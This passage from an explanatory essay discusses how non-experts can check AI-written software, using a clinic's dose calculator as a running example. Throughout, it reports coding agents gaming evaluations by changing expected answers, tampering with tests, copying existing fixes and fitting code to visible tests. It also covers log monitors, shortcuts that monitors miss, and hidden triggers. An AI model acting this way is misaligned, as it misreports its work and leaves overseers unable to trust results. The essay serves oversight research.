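A producer can offer a similar guarantee for more varied work by delivering a proof with the program. The producer states a theorem about the program in a formal language and writes out every step of the proof. A small proof checker confirms that each step follows from fixed rules. Finding the proof may take great skill, but running the checker takes very little, and a dishonest producer can get an invalid proof accepted only if the checker has a fault.

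A theorem can cover every patient, so the verdict no longer depends on a sample of cases. The Qwen Team mention Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no general procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves in a given way. A producer may still be able to prove that one particular program does. If the producer cannot find a proof, the clinic can refuse the program.

Someone still has to judge whether the theorem is the one the clinic wanted. Each of these statements could have a flawless proof:

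- The calculator never returns more than the maximum dose. A program that always returns zero satisfies this.
- The dose is correct for every patient who weighs less than 40 kg and more than 120 kg. This is true of any program, because no such patient exists.
- The dose always matches the pharmacist's table, errors included.

A proof therefore moves the possible gap between measure and goal from the test cases to the statement. This is often an improvement, since a short statement is easier to examine than a long program. But the reader needs to understand both the formal language and the drug's dosing, and the clinic's manager and pharmacist each lack at least one. The clinic also should not let the producer choose the statement, because they could pick one that is easy to satisfy. Even a well-informed reader may overlook something. The Qwen Team observe that people often cannot state everything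 they expect until a counterexample shows them what they left out.

### Rewarding improvement instead of gaming

The clinic may also want rewards that lead suppliers to write better calculators instead of finding new tricks. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) proves that anyone who can reliably design such rewards must have solved a causal inference problem. The paper counts a reward as encouraging *improvement* if people's responses to it raise true quality on average, and as encouraging *gaming* otherwise.

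Suppose the manager notices that calculators with more explanatory comments in their code tend to give better doses. Writing comments may help programmers find their own mistakes, or good programmers may write more comments. Let comments and quality both be normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let their correlation be 0.5. Data on finished calculators would look the same under either explanation. If the manager pays for comments and every supplier adds two units, average quality rises by one unit if comments help, but does not change if good programmers merely write more of them.

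The theorem extends this to any number of variables. A method that always finds a reward that encourages improvement, or correctly reports that none exists, could also show which of two linked variables causes the other. You treat one variable as the quality you want and let people change only the other. The variable they can change is the cause if the method finds a reward that works, and the effect if it reports that none exists. Someone who knows which variables are directly linked could learn the direction of every link by using the method once per link. Observational data is not generally enough to determine these directions, so the method must rely on causal knowledge from elsewhere. The proof assumes that some change to a cause can always improve its effect on average, which holds in many standard models but not in all.

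The producer's response depends on how much effort each change takes, as well as on which features are causes. In one of their examples, a rule that rewards only an effect of quality still leads to improvement, because people can raise that effect with less effort if they also improve the underlying cause. A hidden-test score can work the same way. The score doesn't make a calculator good, but if a supplier cannot see the test cases, writing the right formula may be the easiest way to raise it.

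The manager therefore needs to know which changes make a calculator better and which are easy for suppliers to make. This requires some knowledge of how calculators are produced, but far less than it takes to write one. Miller and colleagues say that their results are "not hardness results per se", and experiments can supply causal knowledge that past data cannot. A hospital group could pay a randomly chosen half of its suppliers for code comments and have a pharmacist test all the calculators on new patients. The experiment would miss any harm that the pharmacist's cases do not reveal, and the group would have to repeat it once suppliers found an easier way to produce comments, such as having a language model add them after the code is finished.

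## How much a checker must know about how the work was made

A manager who pays suppliers for code comments needs to know whether comments make a calculator better, but does not need to be able to write a calculator. Knowledge of how work is made comes in degrees, and a non-expert may be able to acquire the less demanding ones.

### Four levels of knowledge

For the dose calculator, the levels are:

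1. *A record of the steps taken.* A log shows that the agent opened the file with the pharmacist's answers and changed a number in it.
2. *The ability to recognise a shortcut in the finished work.* Someone opens the program and notices a list of forty patients, each with a stored dose.
3. *A causal account of why the work gives its results.* Someone can explain that this patient's dose is low because the program allows for slow kidneys, and can predict how it will change if the patient gains ten kilograms.
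4. *The skill to make the work.* Someone could have written the calculator.

The last three roughly build on one another, but the record is independent of them. An excellent programmer who sees only the finished calculator cannot tell whether the agent worked out the formula or copied it. A manager who has the log might be able to tell, even without understanding the code.

A non-expert can partly test a causal account by checking its predictions. If a programmer explains that the calculator halves the dose for patients with the worst grade of kidney function, the manager can enter such a patient and check the dose. The account may still leave out a rare trigger that none of its predictions cover.

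### Which failure needs which level

The table takes failures from the earlier examples and gives the least knowledge of production that would reveal each one.

| What went wrong | Variant | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| The best of a hundred programs was partly lucky | Regressional | None, since new cases correct the estimate |
| The winning program is a lookup table | Extremal | None if someone runs new cases, otherwise recognising a shortcut |
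| The winner shows so many warnings that nurses ignore them | Extremal | A causal account, or a day spent watching the nurses |
| The agent changed the expected answers | Causal | A record, and someone who knows the right doses |
| The agent added a line of code for each failing case | Causal | Recognising a shortcut |
| Suppliers add useless comments because the clinic pays for them | Causal | A causal account |
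| A supplier removed programs from its catalogue to steer the choice | Adversarial | A record that includes the removed programs |
| A rare trigger changes the dose | Adversarial | A causal account of every part of the program, and often the skill to write it |

A checker needs to know the least about how the work was made when the failure is regressional, because the luck comes from how the program happens to match the test cases. Reading the winning program's code would not show how lucky its score was.

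For extremal failure, it helps to know just how many versions the agent tried. In the earlier example, the chance that the winner was a lookup table rose from 1% with ten candidates to 99% with five thousand, so a manager could judge from the count alone whether a lookup table was likely.

The filtered catalogue was manipulated through the choice of which programs to leave out. Each program in it is honest work, so a programmer could read them all without finding anything wrong. However skilled the checker is, they also need a record of how the catalogue was made.

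Only the rare trigger clearly requires a highly skilled checker, because its author can make it look like ordinary code. The checker has to explain what each part of the code is for and notice when an explanation doesn't hold. Someone who has written such calculators has an advantage because they know which parts a calculator needs and which are odd.

### What a record adds to the final tests

*The Verification Horizon*, published by the Qwen Team in June 2026, measures how much final tests miss when nobody looks at the steps. The team trains coding agents on real faults from open-source projects, and each repair passes or fails on tests drawn from the project's history. Before training, the team closed some obvious leaks by removing later changes, which might contain the repair, from the projects' histories and cutting off internet access for tasks that did not need it.

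An automated review of the agents' logs then flagged seven kinds of suspect behaviour. Copied repairs could pass the tests like any others. Overall, 60.0% of runs passed, and among the 4.3% in which the agent retrieved an existing solution, 72.3% passed.

Most of the other shortcuts were associated with below-average pass rates. Runs that tampered with the testing machinery passed 41.5% of the time, and runs that fitted the code to the visible tests passed 51.6%. The Qwen Team takes this as a sign that its precautions had made these shortcuts less effective. Agents may also resort to them when a task is going badly, in which case the low pass rates partly reflect harder tasks. Conversely, the higher pass rate for copied solutions may partly reflect easier tasks, since solutions may be easiest to find for well-known faults.

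The team then trained a model with and without a monitor that read the whole log of each run, including its commands, the files it opened and edited, and its use of the network. The monitor compared the log with a list of suspicious patterns, and a match reduced the reward. From time to time, an AI reviewer looked through recent runs for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the list. Averaged over three sets of repair tasks, the results were:

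| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed and did not trigger the monitor ("clean") | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed but triggered the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The last row is the sum of the other two. From that row, a checker who had the final tests but not the logs would have concluded that the model trained without the monitor was better. But on SWE-bench Verified, more than half of that model's passes had triggered the monitor. Its clean score also fell sharply late in training, while its raw pass rate could keep rising.

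These figures depend on the monitor's definition of "clean", so a shortcut it does not recognise counts as honest work. Training that penalises known shortcuts can also steer the model towards ones the monitor misses, which would raise the clean score. The Qwen Team updated its list of shortcuts to counter this, but its AI reviewer could miss some too. The team was also testing its own model with its own monitor, mostly to support its training method. An outside group could settle much of the doubt by reading a random sample of the runs marked clean.

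The clinic could use a simpler version. Before the work starts, the manager lists in plain words the actions the agent may not take, such as opening the hidden cases, changing the expected answers or sending patient records outside the clinic. Someone then searches the log for those actions. The log has to come from the system that runs the agent, and the agent must not be able to edit it.

### What non-experts make of the steps

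A log of a long job may contain thousands of entries, and a manager who reads them may not know which ones matter. Several recent studies have tested whether people without the relevant skill are better at judging AI work when they can see how the AI did it.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an AI's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement, and most of the problems were too hard for them to solve. One group saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's *reasoning trace*, the text it writes before answering, or an explanation that the researchers had a model write afterwards. Each group had 25 people. Four of the five groups compare as follows:

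| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Answer and arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures support a milder reading. People who saw the trace accepted more of the correct answers and the same share of the wrong ones, so it helped them somewhat, though not in catching errors. People who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted the smallest share of wrong ones. However, each group judged only about a hundred wrong answers, and chance often produces a seven-point gap between samples of that size.

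The participants were poor judges of whether a trace had helped them. When they called it helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and were right 56% of the time. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and were right 67% of the time.

A reasoning trace is also weaker evidence than a log because the model writes the trace. Palod and colleagues cite research in which such text did not faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer. An agent's account of its work on the calculator can be wrong in the same ways as the calculator, since the agent produced both.

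Accurate accounts do not solve the problem either. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in an AI's analyses of sales data. The participants saw a plain-language description of what the code did, which the researchers had checked for accuracy. They were warned that the AI often makes mistakes, and the best performers received a bonus. Even so, the first ten participants did not reliably catch any of the flaws, and each missed some serious ones.

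Noticing many of these flaws required no technical knowledge. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. In a second survey, the researchers set out the AI's steps one by one, and eight of nine noticed. When they added two alternatives to each step, only four of nine did, perhaps because the alternatives were technical and distracting.

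A clear list of steps therefore helped when the flaw was visible in a step, but much less with other flaws. Participants in the first survey were better at spotting explicit mistakes than omissions. Most overlooked that the AI had tried to explain peaks in sales without considering holidays, which people in marketing know about. A manager reading a calculator's log would face the same difficulty, because the log lists what the agent did and would not show a patient group that the agent left out.

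Two studies suggest that checking an agent's work is easier when people can see how it was done. *HANSEL* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and lets the user interact with them, for instance to see that the agent had searched in the wrong place. In a study with 14 people, the system made checking quicker and less tiring. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), participants said that seeing an agent's work in steps made it easier to verify, but they struggled to judge its choices when they could not tell from the steps why it had made them.

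The agent can give that account itself, but its explanation is most useful when it leads to a prediction that the manager or the pharmacist can test. Some of the researchers interviewed for *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) asked a model to explain code they did not understand, and one felt convinced once the explanation made sense. In several cases in the study's usage logs, users appear to have missed errors that the models had introduced.

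### Recognising a shortcut and judging correctness

If the manager can't interpret the code or the log, another AI model might be able to, but the evidence on AI reviewers looks contradictory. In the EvilGenie experiments, models that saw only the task and the finished code were good at spotting blatant cheating, though there were only twelve confirmed cases. A much larger study found that models can barely tell correct code from incorrect code.

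Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, built the benchmark BOBA-Bench from the histories of 140 open-source projects. It contains 280 chains of twenty requests, each asking the agent to extend the code it has written so far. Hidden tests check the code after every request, but the agent does not learn the result.

The review experiment used wrong pieces of code by ten models, each paired with a correct version that the same model had written for the same request. All ten models then reviewed both versions without knowing which model had written them. They were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Seven were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three were strict, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

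The reviewers could write and run their own tests, and nearly always did. This hardly helped, perhaps because a reviewer that misreads a request will write tests with the same misreading. The three strict reviewers, all from OpenAI, each accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' wrong code.

The test was hard because an agent had already submitted each wrong version as finished, so most of the errors it could find were gone. Models also wrote the requests, and no person has reviewed them yet. If a request left out a detail that the hidden tests required, no reviewer could have known which version was right. To prevent this, Cuadron and Gupta had models from three families compare every request with its tests, but some cases may remain.

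The two results are compatible because the reviewers had different tasks. A reviewer can recognise a shortcut by finding one thing that has no place in honest work, such as a list of stored answers, but to judge correctness, they must compare everything the program does with everything it should do. In BOBA-Bench, the most common failure for nearly all the models was breaking a part of the program unrelated to the request. Another was leaving part of the request undone, and neither failure leaves a suspicious line of code for a reviewer to find.

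Suppose the calculator's formula gives 120 mg for an elderly patient, the maximum dose is 100 mg, and elderly patients should get 20% less. If the program applies the maximum first, the dose is 80 mg. If it applies the reduction first, the dose is 96 mg. Both versions look like careful work, and a programmer could explain how each gets its result. Only the pharmacist, who knows the dosing rule, can say which is correct. To catch such errors, the clinic needs to know more about what the program should do, and knowing more about how it was made would not help.

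Shortcuts aren't always easy to recognise either, and an AI reviewer may miss one that a producer has tried to hide.

### One message from outside

BOBA-Bench also shows how much a checker can help without knowing how the work was made. The ten agents finished an average of 51% of the chains, where a chain counted as finished if the code passed every hidden test after the last request. An unnoticed mistake made the next request about twice as likely to fail. In a second run, the agent received a message after each failed request saying only that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair the code. The average share of chains finished rose to 59%.

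The gain varied from 1 to 22 percentage points between models, and for three of the ten it was too small to distinguish from chance. The repairs also caused a rise of 3 to 9 points in the share of chains in which a test that had passed later failed. More detailed messages helped more, and telling the agent once which tests had failed achieved about as much as repeating the bare message for three rounds.

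The pharmacist could send such a message after recalculating a dose, and could include the patient's details and the correct dose. The pharmacist would miss some faults, so these messages would be less reliable than the hidden tests in the experiment, which checked every request.

Occasional false alarms matter less. When Cuadron and Gupta had the system wrongly reject one in ten correct submissions, completion fell by at most 2 points. Wrongly rejecting half of them lost most of the gain. The strict AI reviewers rejected about half of the correct code and accepted about half of the wrong code, so they would probably be poor substitutes for the pharmacist.

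### Borrowing the knowledge

People often rely on knowledge they do not have themselves. The clinic manager cannot work out doses, and trusts the pharmacist to do it. On this view, the manager does not need to know how the work was made, only to have access to someone who does. METR's maintainers provide evidence for this view, because they rejected many repairs for poor code quality, which the tests did not measure.

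A skilled hired reviewer can still reach the wrong verdict. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result. Each one described a short function that the participants could read. They judged 74% of the correct assertions correctly, but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

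Explanations in plain language did not help overall. Inaccurate or incomplete ones made the programmers more confident than no explanation did, and less accurate than a good one did. Ten other programmers thought aloud as they worked and often compared an assertion with the function's description piece by piece, which can miss an error in how the pieces interact. The study shows that people who can write code may still accept wrong statements about it half the time, but the functions were short exercises, so it does not show how well an engineer would do with several days and a whole program.

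Suppose the manager is 90% confident that the calculator is correct and asks Claude Opus 5.5 to review it. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best reviewer in BOBA-Bench, where it accepted 92% of correct code and 77% of wrong code. If it accepts the calculator, the manager's confidence should rise only to 91.5%, so acceptance provides almost no reassurance here. If it rejects the calculator, the chance of a fault rises from 10% to about 25%, which is a good reason to have the pharmacist test more cases.

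AI reviewers do better when they compare several pieces of work. In an experiment in *The Verification Horizon*, models examined up to four versions of a whole program and scored each one. In 70% of cases, the best model gave its top score to the version that did best on the project's own tests. The versions had been chosen to differ in quality, which made the task easier. A manager with several calculators could therefore use an AI reviewer to decide which one the pharmacist should test first.

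The Qwen Team also found that its reviewers often reviewed badly. Some read the code without running it, some repaired faults before scoring the program, and some excused failed tests. Better instructions raised one model's success rate from 58% to 67%, but an even longer list of rules lowered it to 60%. A manager who writes such instructions needs a set of programs whose quality is already known to find out which version works best.

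### When the verdict becomes the target

A deeper objection to borrowing is that the manager who relies on a reviewer sees only the verdict, which is another observable proxy for the goal. If the clinic pays the supplier when the verdict is favourable, the supplier has a reason to produce whatever the reviewer accepts.

This can happen without bad intent. The strictest reviewer in BOBA-Bench accepted 40% of wrong code. If a supplier submits three wrong calculators in a row, and the reviewer's errors are independent, the reviewer has a 78% chance of accepting at least one.

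Training applies far more pressure than three attempts do. The Qwen Team used AI judges to reward a model for building web pages. Judges that scored the code and still pictures of the page gave higher marks to longer code, and the model learned to write longer and longer code. The team then tried a judge that scored what happened when a program clicked through the page in a browser. The code stopped growing, and the model did better on test tasks. In this case, the judges that looked at how the page was built were easier to fool than the one that relied more on what the page did.

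Reviewers are still useful despite this objection, but the clinic should protect their verdicts as it would a hidden test, by giving the supplier little feedback and few attempts. Using several AI reviewers helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A model should not review its own work.

Unlike a fixed set of tests, a reviewer can look for problems nobody listed in advance. An engineer who opens the calculator to check its formula may notice that it sends data to an unknown address. To get past a good engineer, a supplier has to anticipate what the engineer will find odd, which may take more skill than doing the work honestly. This protection is weaker when the reviewer is an AI that the supplier can also use, because the supplier can try out a trick on it thousands of times before delivery.

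The manager can also test the reviewer by results. Suppose the clinic has twenty calculators that the pharmacist has tested thoroughly. A programmer changes one number in the formula of ten of them, and the pharmacist confirms that each change makes some doses wrong. The manager sends all twenty for review without saying which are faulty. A reviewer who accepts 77% of wrong code would, on average, catch only two or three of the ten, and the manager could see this without reading any code.

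Such a trial measures how well the reviewer finds ordinary mistakes. It is a much weaker test of whether the reviewer can find faults that a producer has deliberately hidden, because the programmer who changed the numbers didn't try to hide the changes. To test that, the clinic would have to hire someone good at hiding faults, and the manager would again depend on knowledge that only an expert has.
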